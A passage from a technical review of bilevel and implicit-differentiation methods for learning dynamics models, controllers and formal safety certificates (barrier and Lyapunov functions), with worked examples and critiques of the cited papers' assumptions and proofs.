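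An adjustable Lagrange multiplier partly corrects this. At the limit, the reward rate of 1 must equal the multiplier times the slope, so the multiplier is 1/7 with the correct gradient and 1/3 with the truncated one. If the updates converge, the multiplier rises until the violation disappears, and the machine settles at u = 1 with either gradient. The correction is less complete with many policy parameters, because a single multiplier can scale the safety gradient but not change its direction. The policy may then meet the limit but give up more reward than necessary.

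### Choosing a model for the policy it produces

So far, the model has been fitted to predict the data. Placed at the upper level, it can instead be chosen for how well the resulting policy performs in the real environment. This matters because the model with the best predictions may not yield the best policy, a problem called objective mismatch.

For example, a robot is passing a ledge where a single gust will push it 10 cm towards the edge or 10 cm away, with equal probability. If the model can predict only one outcome, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is no push. A policy optimised in that model may pass 5 cm from the edge, in which case the robot falls half the time. A model that always predicts a push of 10 cm towards the edge has twice the average squared error, but its policy keeps the robot far enough away that it never falls. More data would not help the first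 model, because no other single prediction has a smaller average squared error. Anand and colleagues also stress that the mismatch can persist with good data coverage if the environment is random and the objective has sharp thresholds.

A model with too little capacity has the same problem, since it has to leave something out, and prediction error is a poor guide to what the controller can do without. In 2021, *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* introduced optimal model design (OMD), which trains the model through the chain

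model → action-value function → policy → real return.

The lower level solves a consistency equation, in which the action value Q(s, a) equals the model's predicted reward plus γ times the value of its predicted next state. The policy chooses actions with high Q more often. Each of these steps can be differentiated directly except solving the consistency equation, and the implicit function theorem gives the derivative of that solution.

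With neural networks, OMD uses a more practical version in which the follower minimises the squared violation of the consistency equation (the Bellman error) on transitions generated by the model. The leader adjusts the model so that the resulting Q also has a low Bellman error on real transitions. The algorithm replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, and by default the follower takes one gradient step per model update.

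These approximations had surprisingly little effect on CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Neither restoring the inverse Hessian nor taking 3 or 10 follower steps changed returns significantly. The paper suggests that the Hessian may be nearly singular, and that its inverse may be useful only very close to the follower's exact solution. The structure of the problem probably helps too. In the skid example, the implicit term has to balance a direct term, so doubling the estimated response by replacing H⁻¹ with 1 would slow the vehicle to a speed of 1/3. OMD's upper objective has no direct term, since the model affects it only through Q. If Q has no remaining error on real data, the gradient is zero with or without the inverse. But without a direct term, OMD cannot drop the implicit term altogether, because nothing would be left to train the model.

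The experiments limited what the model could represent and compared OMD with the usual method of fitting the model for prediction. In a system with two states and two actions, OMD earned more reward once the size of the model's parameters was tightly limited. On CartPole, it did better when the model's hidden layers had few units, and also when the state contained between 16 and 512 extra dimensions of noise. Results on a simulated running robot followed the same pattern.

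With 1 or 3 hidden units per layer, OMD's models predicted the next state worse than a randomly initialised network did. In one run with a single unit, the model predicted a nearly constant velocity and unrealistic positions for the cart, yet the policy earned the maximum return of 500. The model fitted for prediction followed the fluctuations in velocity with its one unit, but its policy did much worse.

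OMD also has a tighter error bound. For known rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the error in Q for a prediction-fitted model is 4,950 times the largest error in its next-state probabilities, summed over next states. For OMD, it is 100 times the largest error that the model introduces into a one-step value target. The two multipliers are not directly comparable because they apply to different errors. An error in the probabilities can produce a value-target error 49.5 times as large, which accounts for the whole difference. OMD's advantage is that it reduces the value-target error directly instead of relying on accurate predictions to reduce it.

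### Differentiating predictions instead of parameters

The Hessian is singular partly because the follower is described by its network weights, and different weights can represent the same function. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore treat the follower as a function and differentiate with respect to its output. Squared error is not convex in the weights, but it is strongly convex in the prediction, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This makes the best response and its derivative unique.

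Functional implicit differentiation replaces the vector v with an adjoint function, which a second network can learn by ordinary regression. For the Bellman error on CartPole, the second derivative with respect to the prediction is 1, so the adjoint needs no network and is the gap between the value target computed from the real transition and the follower's current value. The gradient changes the model so that its predicted next states and rewards have the same value as the real ones. Computing the gradient never requires second derivatives with respect to network weights.

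On CartPole, Petrulionyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with OMD and prediction fitting, using ten runs per method. When the model had 32 hidden units, enough to represent the task well, their method and prediction fitting both reached the maximum reward of 5 on the study's scale, while OMD reached 4. With 3 hidden units, their method matched OMD, and both clearly beat prediction fitting. Their method also predicted the next state consistently better than OMD did, so some of OMD's prediction error must come from how it computes its gradient rather than from training the model for control.

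Fitting the model for prediction did not reduce performance in the 32-unit case, so objective mismatch seems to matter little on this task when an accurate model can be learned. The case for a control-oriented model is strongest when the environment is too complex to model fully. Such environments are common in robotics, but CartPole has only four state variables, so it is weak evidence about them.

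Petrulionyte and colleagues also ran a rare comparison of the four families of nested methods, though on a problem from causal statistics. The task was to estimate the effect of a treatment, represented by images, when a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Across 20 runs with 5,000 training samples, approximate linear solves and unrolling did notably worse than the functional method, and the gradient penalty also did worse. The penalty on the follower's excess loss sometimes did about as well as the functional method, but its results varied more and some runs were very bad.

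### Differentiating a policy-gradient fixed point

OMD computes its policy from action values by a fixed formula. Most robot controllers are instead networks trained directly by policy gradients, and for these Anand and colleagues derived the sensitivity in 2026. Let θ be the parameters of a simulator, including its rewards, and φ those of the policy trained in it. Policy-gradient training stops where

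G(φ, θ) = E[ ∇_φ log π(a | s) · Q_θ(s, a) ] = 0,

where the average is over simulated states and actions and Q_θ is the action value in the simulator. The implicit function theorem then gives

dφ/dθ = −(∂G/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂G/∂θ.

The matrix ∂G/∂θ measures how the policy gradient changes when the simulator changes. For example, making the simulated drone heavier changes both the value of each action and the states the drone reaches. The matrix ∂G/∂φ plays the role of H and converts this change in the gradient into a shift in the trained policy. It combines the curvature of the policy's log-probabilities with the effects of a policy change on action values and visited states. Simulated trajectories are enough to estimate both matrices.

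In simulation, the algorithm trains the policy for a number of steps and computes how sensitive the policy is to θ. At the upper level, it then runs the policy in the real environment and changes θ in the direction that raises the real return. Training in simulation does not have to finish before each change to θ, provided that the policy learns faster than the simulator changes.

Anand and colleagues present their three experiments as illustrations rather than benchmarks. In all of them, a second simulation with different parameters stood in for reality. The first used a random system with three states and two actions, and the second used a one-dimensional linear system with noise. Both started from five randomly chosen simulators, and the return converged in both, which supports the formula. However, the experiments needed a lot of data. The runs on the three-state system lasted about 6,000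 outer updates with 1,000 "real" steps each, or about six million steps.

In the third experiment, which was closer to a practical task, a drone moving in a vertical plane had to hover at a target point. Its true mass was 33 grams, but the simulator started with half that. The policy trained only in this simulator hovered in the wrong place. Adapting the simulator's mass, arm length and reward weights corrected the error. The policy became nearly optimal even though the simulator's mass did not settle at the true value. Continuing to train the policy directly in the "real" environment also reduced the error. The drone experiment left out the Hessian term of the sensitivity formula to save computation, so only the two small systems tested the full formula.

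Anand and colleagues point out that ∂G/∂φ can be nearly singular for large policy networks. Small errors then cause large, unstable changes in the simulator. They recommend damping, small step sizes and monitoring how close the matrix is to singular. These precautions matter a great deal on a physical robot, because each bad simulator update produces a policy that the robot runs.

### When the same model has to support a safety check

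When a model is chosen for the policy it produces, Anand and colleagues' condition for success is that, in every state, the action with the highest value in the simulator also has the highest value in reality. The predicted values and states can be wrong by any amount, as long as the best action stays the same.

That is not enough for a safety check. Suppose the drone's learned mass is 80% of its true mass, and a barrier function is used to check whether the drone can stop before it hits the ground. The drone is falling at 2 m/s and can produce a thrust of 1.5 times its real weight. The model predicts that it will stop within 23 cm, but the real drone needs 41 cm. At a height of 30 cm, the check would pass and the drone would crash. An error in mass that may be harmless for hovering at a target can therefore invalidate the safety certificate.

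The learned model can also lose the environment's transition probabilities. In the two-state experiment, OMD learned a deterministic model with the same optimal action values as the original system. A chance constraint depends on how often rare transitions happen, which a deterministic model does not represent. A large prediction error is also no longer a useful warning sign, since a model trained this way may have one even when it works as intended. OMD also tends to overestimate action values. The 2021 paper suggests that training a model to maximise return may amplify this bias, and OMD needed a second value network to keep the estimates down.

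The upper level has one advantage for safety because the policy is evaluated there on real data. Its objective could include the real cost, so that a model whose policy causes accidents would score badly. But the controller would learn this only after accidents had happened, while a check in the model is supposed to prevent them.

Anand and colleagues offer a way to recover some predictive accuracy without making the policy perform worse. Many simulators usually yield an equally good policy, so the controller can choose the one among them that best predicts the real data.

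In the loaded-machine example, every model that predicts a load of 3·u^k, with k > 0, leads to the right action, u = 1, but the models predict different loads if a faulty actuator delivers 1.2 instead. With k = 0.1, the predicted load is 3.06, barely above the limit, while the real load is 4.66. Fitting k to a single safe measurement at u = 0.9 gives k ≈ 2.29, which predicts 4.55. The measurement leaves the policy unchanged but gives a much better estimate of how dangerous an error would be.

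Anand and colleagues suggest adding the gradient of the prediction error to the simulator's update. With a fixed weight, this is a compromise between return and accuracy, not a strict choice among optimal models. In their three experiments, they updated the simulator for return alone, so they did not test this idea. A model class may also be too limited to contain a model that is both accurate and optimal for control, and such limits were the main reason for training models for control. In that case, it is safer to run the safety check on a second model fitted only for prediction.

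## Learning a controller together with a formal safety certificate

Engineers often train a controller first and then look for a proof that it is safe. If the search fails, they don't learn how to change the controller, and repeating the cycle may never produce a proof. Wang and colleagues therefore moved the search inside the training loop in their joint verification framework (2022, revised 2023). A failed search then yields a gradient that moves the controller towards one that can be proved safe.

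The framework requires more prior knowledge than a neural network model does. The designer must know the system's differential equations, dx/dt = f(x, u; α), except for a few constants α, and an interval that contains each constant. The function f must be a polynomial, but extra state variables can replace many non-polynomial functions. For a pendulum with angle φ, sin φ and cos φ become two state variables whose rates of change are polynomials. Polynomial inequalities describe the starting states, the unsafe states and the whole state space. The controller is a sum of fixed terms weighted by θ.

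### What each level optimises

A barrier function B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- dB/dt ≤ κ·B(x) for every state, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the controlled system moves.

The third condition keeps B at or below B(0)·e^(κt) along any trajectory. This bound is never positive for a trajectory from a starting state, so the system cannot reach the unsafe region. If the constant κ is negative, the system may approach the boundary of the safe region, as under the earlier condition on h.

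Wang and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V to prove that the system settles at a target state. They require that V is never negative and never increases along a trajectory. These conditions are too weak as printed, because V = 0 everywhere satisfies both. To prove convergence, V must be positive everywhere except at the target and must strictly decrease along trajectories.

Let β be the coefficients of the certificate. The rate dB/dt contains products of θ and β, so searching for the controller and the barrier at once is a non-convex problem. With θ and α fixed, only β is left, and the search becomes convex. This is why the certificate has a level of its own. The upper level is

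maximise over θ and α: J(θ, α) − ρ·c*(θ, α)² − ‖α − α₀‖²,

and the lower level supplies

c*(θ, α) = the smallest c ≥ 0 for which some β meets every certificate condition after each is loosened by c.

Here J is the expected return, ρ is a penalty weight and α₀ stands for the true constants. Since α₀ is unknown, the algorithm replaces the last term with a fit to data. The slack c* is zero when an exact certificate exists. Because the lower level is convex, a solver can find the follower's best response to within numerical precision, which is rarely possible when the follower is a neural network.

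### Turning inequalities into a program that a solver can handle

Each barrier condition covers infinitely many states, so no program can check them one by one. One way round this is to show that a polynomial is a sum of squares, since such a polynomial cannot be negative anywhere. For example, 2x² − 2x + 1 equals (1 − x)² + x². In general, a polynomial h(x) is a sum of squares if

h(x) = w(x)ᵀ·Q·w(x),

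where w(x) is a list of monomials and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that the right-hand side is never negative. In the example, w = (1, x) and Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in Q and β. Together with the requirement on Q, they form a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers.

Most of the conditions only have to hold in part of the state space. Suppose a platform drifts away from its centre according to dx/dt = αx + u, and the controller pushes it back with u = −θx. The platform starts within |x| ≤ 1, and |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Take B = x² − 2 and κ = 0.

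- The starting states satisfy 1 − x² ≥ 0, and −B = 1 + (1 − x²), so B is negative there.
- The unsafe states satisfy x² − 4 ≥ 0, and B = 2 + (x² − 4), so B is positive there.
- The rate condition requires −dB/dt = 2(θ − α)x² to be a sum of squares, which is true exactly when θ ≥ α.

In larger problems, the solver multiplies the inequalities that define each region by sum-of-squares polynomials, which it chooses along with β.

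The slack c is the largest amount by which any coefficient may differ from its target. With B fixed as above, c* is 2(α − θ) when θ is below α and zero otherwise. The slack has no direct physical meaning, and a small value can still allow a large violation. For example, one system that Wang and colleagues test has states as large as 100 and a rate condition that contains x₁⁴. An error of one millionth in the coefficient of x₁⁴ changes the polynomial by 100 at the edge of the state space.

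The printed sum-of-squares conditions also allow the trivial solution B = 0, because they only require B ≥ 0 on unsafe states. Requiring B to be at least some small positive number on those states would exclude it. The published plots show nonzero barrier functions, so the code presumably includes such a margin or something equivalent.

The alternative is a linear program based on Handelman's theorem. If a region consists of the points where certain polynomials are non-negative, then their products are non-negative there too. The program solves for non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of these products, up to a chosen degree, equal to the target polynomial. For instance, x and 1 − x are non-negative on the interval from 0 to 1, so x² − x + 1 = x·x + (1 − x) is too. Matching coefficients again gives linear equations, but there is no matrix constraint.

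Both methods are incomplete, because some polynomials are positive on a region but cannot be written in the required form at the chosen degree. A controller can therefore be safe even when c* is positive.

Training at the upper level requires the derivative of c* with respect to θ. Wang and colleagues treat the lower level as a chain of three steps: translating θ into a standard cone program, solving that program and translating the solution back. They find the derivative of the solving step by implicit differentiation, then multiply the derivatives of all three steps. For the platform, the derivative of c* is −2 when θ is below α, so the penalty makes the controller act more strongly.

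### One iteration of the algorithm

Training starts from θ = 0 and repeats six steps until c* = 0.

1. Run the current controller, and stop early if the state enters a shielding set. This set contains every state from which some α in the known intervals could lead to an unsafe state at the next time step.
2. Update α from the changes in state between adjacent time steps.
3. Work backwards through the recorded run to compute the gradient of the return.
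4. Solve the semidefinite or linear program for c* and β, and differentiate c* with respect to θ.
5. Move θ in the direction ∇J − 2ρ·c*·∇c*.
6. Increase ρ.

Step 3 uses the recursion

V_θ = r_u·π_θ + γ·V′_x·f_u·π_θ + γ·V′_θ,

in which subscripts are derivatives, V is the return from the current time step onwards, r is the reward, f is now the discrete-time model and primes mark the next time step. The first term is the effect of θ on the immediate reward. The second is its effect on the next state, and the third is its effect on later actions. The states come from the recorded run, so the model only has to supply derivatives.

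Wang and colleagues describe training as safe because of the shield, but the shield looks only one step ahead, so this depends on being able to stop at once. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m in a time step of 0.1 seconds but needs 40 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so the shield would react far too late. In a simulation the run just ends, which avoids the problem but provides little evidence that a real car would be safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the one-step limit and rely on the barrier function for safety after training.

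### Why the model should not help with the proof

The upper objective contains both θ and α, and c* depends on both. An optimiser that followed the objective as written could reduce c* either by improving the controller or by changing the model so that the same controller is easier to certify. Only the last term of the objective, the identification error, penalises such a change to the model.

The platform shows how harmful this can be. Suppose that the true value of α is 1 and that control effort costs θ², so the upper objective is

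−θ² − 4ρ·(α − θ)² − (α − 1)²

whenever θ is below α. The table compares maximising all of it over both variables with fitting α to the data alone.

| How α is chosen | ρ | θ | α | Slack in the model | Slack in the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objective | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Whole objective | 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Data only | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
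| Data only | 10 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Optimising the whole objective always makes the slack in the model smaller, so the controller looks closer to a proof of safety when it is actually much further away. A larger penalty hardly helps, because the model and the controller move towards each other. In the limit of a large penalty, θ and α both equal 1/2 and the certificate is exact, but the real platform drifts outwards at a rate of 0.5x. From x = 1, it reaches the unsafe region after about 1.4 time units. Giving the identification error 100 times more weight raises the limit for θ and α to 0.99, which is still too low.

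The return creates a similar incentive, since a model that predicts more reward also raises the objective. Joint optimisation caused this distortion in the earlier example of the skidding vehicle.

The published algorithm avoids both problems because step 2 does not use the return or the slack. The gradients from steps 3 and 4 update only the controller. The algorithm therefore does not maximise the stated objective over α, and this departure from the formula is essential for safety.

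It also leaves out the controller's effect on the fitted model, which caused trouble in earlier examples. The omission matters less here because the equations have the correct form, so the constants are the same wherever the data come from. A good fit therefore does not depend on the policy, as long as the data are varied enough. For example, if a constant multiplies x₁³ and the controller keeps x₁ near zero, the recorded run contains almost no information about that constant.

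### The four examples

Wang and colleagues tested the framework in simulation on systems with two to six states.

- The two-state system follows dx₁/dt = α₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = α₂x₁³ + u. Its controller has to avoid a disc of radius 0.5.
- The pendulum has an unknown gravitational constant between 9 and 10.5.
- The lane-keeping car has four states: its lateral position error, lateral velocity, heading error and rate of turn. It needs both a barrier and a Lyapunov function.
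- The attitude control problem has six states and three torques, and its controller is a cubic polynomial.

The baseline was a stochastic value gradient method, which computes the gradient of the return in the same way but gets no gradient from the certificate. It used the same parameter identification, and the shield protected it during testing as well as training. In the two problems with unsafe regions, it was also penalised for coming too close to them. Wang and colleagues searched for a certificate after every iteration of the baseline.

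| Example and property | Certificate degree (linear / semidefinite) | Seconds per iteration (linear / semidefinite) | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system, safety | 2 / 2 | 0.58 / 0.95 | Controller unsafe |
| Pendulum, stability | 2 / 2 | 0.81 / 1.03 | No certificate up to degree 6 |
| Lane keeping, safety | 6 / 4 | 14.8 / 2.55 | No certificate up to degree 6 |
| Lane keeping, stability | 2 / 2 | 0.40 / 0.45 | Certificate of degree 2 |
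| Attitude control, stability | 2 / 2 | 6.52 / 7.32 | No certificate up to degree 6 |

The framework found every certificate it looked for, while the baseline found one out of five. This is good evidence that feedback from the proof search helps. However, the two-state system is the only one where the baseline was shown to be unsafe. In the other cases where no certificate was found, the search may have missed one, or a valid one may have had a different form.

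The pendulum may also be easier to control than it looks. Wang and colleagues call it inverted, but the sign in their printed equation is that of a pendulum hanging down, with the target at the bottom. Friction alone would bring such a pendulum to rest at the target. The sign could be a misprint.

The linear program usually ran slightly faster than the semidefinite program, but in lane keeping it needed a barrier of higher degree and took almost six times as long. It scaled better to larger problems. For attitude control with certificates of degree 6, it had 4,849 variables, compared with 26,502 for the semidefinite program. The semidefinite program timed out at degrees 5 and 6, while the linear one finished. Finding a certificate is NP-hard even for a fixed controller, and Wang and colleagues note that comparable methods at the time also dealt mainly with small systems.

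### What the theorems guarantee

If training ends with c* = 0, the certificate is valid for the identified constants. In the experiments, α always converged to its true value, but Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this. A small error in α can invalidate the proof for the real platform. If α is identified as 0.95 instead of 1, a controller with θ = 0.97 has an exact certificate covering infinite time, but the real platform drifts slowly outwards and, from x = 1, reaches the unsafe region after about 23 time units.

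A second result is that the controller's updates reach a stationary point, where the gradient of the upper objective is zero. This requires a smooth objective, suitable step lengths and a fixed ρ, but the algorithm keeps raising ρ. c* may still be above zero at a stationary point, in which case there is no certificate.

In the platform example, this can happen even without a bad local optimum. When α is correct, the best controller for a given ρ has c* = 2/(1 + 4ρ), which is positive for every finite ρ. As in the loaded-machine example, the squared penalty leaves a small violation. The loop would then stop only if a step overshot or the program treated a small slack as zero, but a small slack does not prove that the conditions hold. Requiring a safety margin in the conditions would solve this.

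The strongest theorem says that the controllers approach a global solution of the original constrained problem. Its proof compares each controller θ_k with the best controller that has a certificate, θ̄. If θ_k maximises the penalised objective exactly, then

c*(θ_k)² ≤ (J(θ_k) − J(θ̄)) / ρ_k,

and the right-hand side goes to zero as ρ_k grows. If returns differ by at most 100, for example, a penalty weight of one million brings the slack down to 0.01. The theorem assumes that a certifiable controller exists and that every update finds the exact global maximum. Gradient steps do not find it in general, so the theorem supports the formulation but does not describe what the algorithm does.

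The proof also assumes a fixed model, but the constrained problem as printed lets the optimiser choose α and has no term for identification error. A global solution could therefore pair a good controller with an inaccurate model.

### Other ways to learn from a failed proof

The gradient of a slack variable is only one possible signal. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) put the certificate in an outer loop around cost-limited reinforcement learning and adjusted it to reduce violations of its own conditions. They checked its validity numerically but did not prove it.

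Counterexamples can also guide training, and this works with neural networks. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller and certificate until they have no errors on sampled states, then runs a complete verifier. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, training continues with extra samples from around that state. The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexamples, which proves that the conditions hold. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett object that it is unclear which points to add and how many.

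Chaudhury and colleagues instead compute a box for each time step that contains every state the system can reach at that step. The box's edges are differentiable with respect to the controller, so training can push the boxes away from obstacles and keep them small. In a test on a wheeled vehicle, two controllers behaved almost identically, but the one trained with more weight on small boxes had much tighter bounds. This training signal also rewards easy verification, but it acts on the controller rather than on a learned model. Because the dynamics are known and fixed, training cannot distort them to produce a proof about the wrong system.

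*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also computes certified bounds during training to produce controllers that are easier to verify. This matters because verification can be slow; the paper reports that an earlier method took 8.9 hours to verify one controller for a planar quadrotor.

### Certificates that allow for model error

Wang and colleagues suggest treating the identification error as a bounded disturbance and designing the certificate to withstand it, but they did not do this in their experiments. Several groups have since worked on such certificates.

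Set-membership identification, which *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) surveys, keeps every model that could have produced the data. A guarantee that holds for all of them also covers the real system, even if the data are never enough to identify the correct model. Suppose the platform's speed at x = 1 with no control is measured as 0.95, with an error of at most 0.1. Then α must lie between 0.85 and 1.05, and any controller with θ ≥ 1.05 is safe for every possible value. Distorting the model also no longer makes safety easier to prove, because the proof must hold for every model in the set.

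Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, come closest to a robust version of the framework. They assume that the dynamics are a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, and they train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function V. In place of dV/dt < 0, they require

2·(dV/dt in the fitted model) + μ·‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + (1/μ)·‖Z₀†Z‖² < 0.

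Here Δ bounds the combined measurement errors, Z contains the values of the known functions at the current state, and Z₀† is the pseudo-inverse of their values in the data. Errors in the data can change dV/dt by at most the product of ‖Δᵀ∇V‖ and ‖Z₀†Z‖. The two extra terms add up to at least twice that product, so V decreases under every model consistent with the data. Training adjusts the positive number μ along with the two networks.

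They tested this on a truly inverted pendulum, using 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. A solver confirmed the condition everywhere except in a small ball around the upright position, where they used a separate argument based on a linear approximation. That argument needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics, but they only estimated this bound from densely spaced samples, so this part of the proof is not fully rigorous.

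Hu and colleagues also found that more data made the certificate harder to obtain. Their error bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, from 0.1 for 50 samples to about 0.45 for 1,000, the largest number for which they obtained a certificate. More samples also constrain the coefficients more tightly, which offsets some of this growth, but the method cannot make use of random errors' tendency to cancel out. The method is also narrower than the 2022 framework, because it stabilises the system without maximising a reward and uses data from a single experiment that covers the whole region, including states that a cautious controller would avoid.

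*Learning Robust Safety Controllers for Uncertain Input-Affine Polynomial Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and Lavaei, 2024) uses sum-of-squares programming to find a controller and a barrier, which certifies safety rather than stability, directly from recorded states and inputs. The controller keeps the system safe for unlimited time under any disturbance within a known bound. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) designs a barrier and a linear controller together for linear systems with bounded disturbances, using a single semidefinite program and therefore no nested loop. But treating a parameter error as a bounded disturbance works only in a limited region. An error of 0.05 in the platform's α acts like a disturbance of 0.05·|x|, which stays below 0.1 only while |x| is less than 2.

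Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, use a Bayesian method to avoid hard error bounds. They draw many sets of parameters that are plausible given the data, construct a barrier from some of them, and test it on the rest. If the barrier passes, it is valid for the real system with high probability. The method works even when sensors do not measure the full state, but it relies on a correct prior distribution. It also certifies a given system but does not learn a controller.

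*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) provides evidence that joint training still helps when the proof has to cover many systems. In its pendulum example, the response to control could be up to 25% stronger or weaker than expected. The certified region had an area of 6.0 before training, 7.1 after training only the certificate, and 8.1 after training the controller too. The comparison covers one small system with a fixed range of uncertainty.

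Other methods adapt to the parameters during operation. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the controller and Lyapunov function depend on a parameter that varies over time, so the method suits parameters that sensors can measure. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) combines a barrier with an online parameter estimator and allows for disturbances and the remaining parameter error. Checking its conditions does not require the true parameters, but the system must start inside a safe set that allows for the initial uncertainty.

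*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the validity of learned certificates under approximation error and verification for high-dimensional systems as open problems. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a learned certificate against the system's actual trajectories, because the certificate may be wrong. The monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It does not limit how long a faulty certificate can go undetected, so the system may enter the unsafe region before enough evidence has accumulated.

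## Learning a stochastic model, a barrier function and a policy together

The joint verification framework requires the system's differential equations to be known except for a few constants. Often nobody knows them, and wind or friction can make the same action lead to a different result each time. Wang and colleagues designed their soft-barrier method (2022, revised 2023) for such environments, using neural networks for the environment model, the barrier function and the policy. The designer still has to know the reward function, the starting states and the unsafe region, but not the form of the dynamics, as long as they are smooth. The barrier is called "soft" because training only pushes the network towards meeting the barrier's conditions, and no solver checks that it meets them.

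### What the two levels optimise

The model predicts the next state as

s′ = G(s, π(s)) + Σ(s)·w,

where w is Gaussian noise. The network G gives the average next state, and the network Σ gives the size of the noise, which can differ from state to state. Let θ, α and β be the parameters of the policy, the model and the barrier. The upper level is

maximise over θ and α: J(θ) − λ·η*(θ, α)² − L(θ, α).

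Here J is the return, λ is a penalty weight, and L is the likelihood loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the recorded states. The loss is high if the model's predictions are far from the data, or if the model predicts much less noise than the data contain.

The lower level supplies η*, an upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe region. It is the smallest η for which some β gives a function B that meets the earlier barrier conditions for random dynamics. B must be nonnegative everywhere, at least 1 on unsafe states and at most η on starting states. It must also satisfy E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s), where s′ is the model's next state after s, which makes B a supermartingale along simulated runs.

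We can see why η bounds the risk by stopping each simulated run when it enters the unsafe region, or after T steps if it never does. B does not rise on average at any step before the stop, so its average value at the stop is at most η. At the stop, B is at least 1 for runs that ended in the unsafe region and at least 0 for all others. If a fraction p of the runs became unsafe, the average is at least p, so p ≤ η. The argument does not depend on what B does after a run becomes unsafe. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses this fact to simplify the last condition, by treating the system as frozen once it leaves the safe set.

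For example, a cart moves along a track with positions 0 to 10. Position 0 is a dock, where the cart stops permanently, and position 10 is a pit. In between, it moves one position per second, in either direction with equal probability. The function B(x) = x/10 meets all the conditions, so a cart that starts at position 1 falls into the pit with a probability of at most 0.1.

Now suppose that a better policy lowers the chance of each move towards the pit to 0.4. B(x) = x/10 is still valid and gives a bound of 0.1, but B(x) = (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5^10 − 1) is also valid and gives 0.009. The lower level has to find the barrier with the lowest bound, because otherwise the bound used by the upper level can stay at 0.1 even though the policy has improved.

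### One round of training

Wang and colleagues do not solve this nested problem directly. Each round of their algorithm has three steps.

1. Run the policy in the real environment and in the model, and take a gradient step on α to reduce the likelihood loss. Repeat this several times.
2. Simulate new runs in the model and compute their average return and a barrier loss.
3. Take one gradient step on θ to raise the return and lower the barrier loss, and one on β to lower the barrier loss.

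The barrier loss is the sum of three averages:

mean of B(s) over starting states + mean of 1 − B(s) over unsafe states + mean of E[B(s′)] − B(s) over simulated steps.

Estimating E[B(s′)] requires many next states sampled from the same current state. A real robot in the middle of a run provides only one, but the model can generate as many as needed. The model also lets the gradient pass from the barrier through the predicted next state to the policy's action. Only the likelihood loss updates the model, so training does not distort the model to make the proof easier.

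The barrier is trained for only one step per round, so it is never a full best response to the current policy and model. The policy's gradient also omits how the barrier will change in response to the policy. This omission matters less than in the skidding-vehicle example because the leader's safety penalty is the follower's own loss. At the minimum of that loss, a small change in β has no first-order effect on it, so the omitted implicit term would be zero if the barrier were fully trained. With one step per round, the term is not zero, and the error depends on how far the barrier is from that minimum.

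The algorithm also replaces the penalty λ·η*² with the barrier loss. The gradient of the squared penalty is proportional to η*, so the penalty affects the policy less as the bound improves. At η* = 0.02, its gradient with respect to the policy is a tenth as large as at η* = 0.2, if η* is equally sensitive to the policy at both points. The gradient of the barrier loss has no factor of η* or λ, so the algorithm's trade-off between return and safety differs from the one in the stated problem.

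### Averages in place of conditions at every state

The bound on unsafe probability requires the barrier's conditions to hold at every state, but the loss contains only averages. A low average over starting states can hide a dangerous one. If B is 0.01 at 99 of 100 starting states and 0.9 at the last, the average is about 0.02, but the bound for that last state is 0.9.

The third average has a more serious problem. As printed, it counts decreases in B as negative, so they can cancel increases. Over a complete simulated run, the step-to-step changes add up to the final value of B minus its initial value. If a drone starts with B = 0.02, flies through an obstacle where B is 0.95, and comes out with B back at 0.02, the changes add up to zero, so the collision adds nothing to the loss.

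The policy may still learn to avoid obstacles, and the learned policies did avoid them in tests. If the code treats the current state as fixed when it differentiates each step, the gradient pushes every action towards a lower B, but the printed formula does not show whether the code does this. Training still does little to make the barrier itself meet the condition on which the bound depends. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, sets the loss to zero wherever a condition holds by at least a small margin, so a state that easily meets the condition can no longer make up for one that violates it.

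A smaller mismatch comes from the sigmoid at the barrier network's output, which keeps B strictly between 0 and 1, so the requirement B ≥ 1 on unsafe states cannot be met exactly. But if B is at least 0.9 on every unsafe state, the same argument still bounds the unsafe probability by η/0.9.

### Does the safety proof hold?

Wang and colleagues claim that as the number of recorded runs goes to infinity, the real environment becomes safe with probability at least 1 − η*. They assume that the true dynamics belong to a finite class of models, that the data cover the state space uniformly, and that the barrier meets its conditions exactly in the learned model. These assumptions are strong, and the proof contains two errors.

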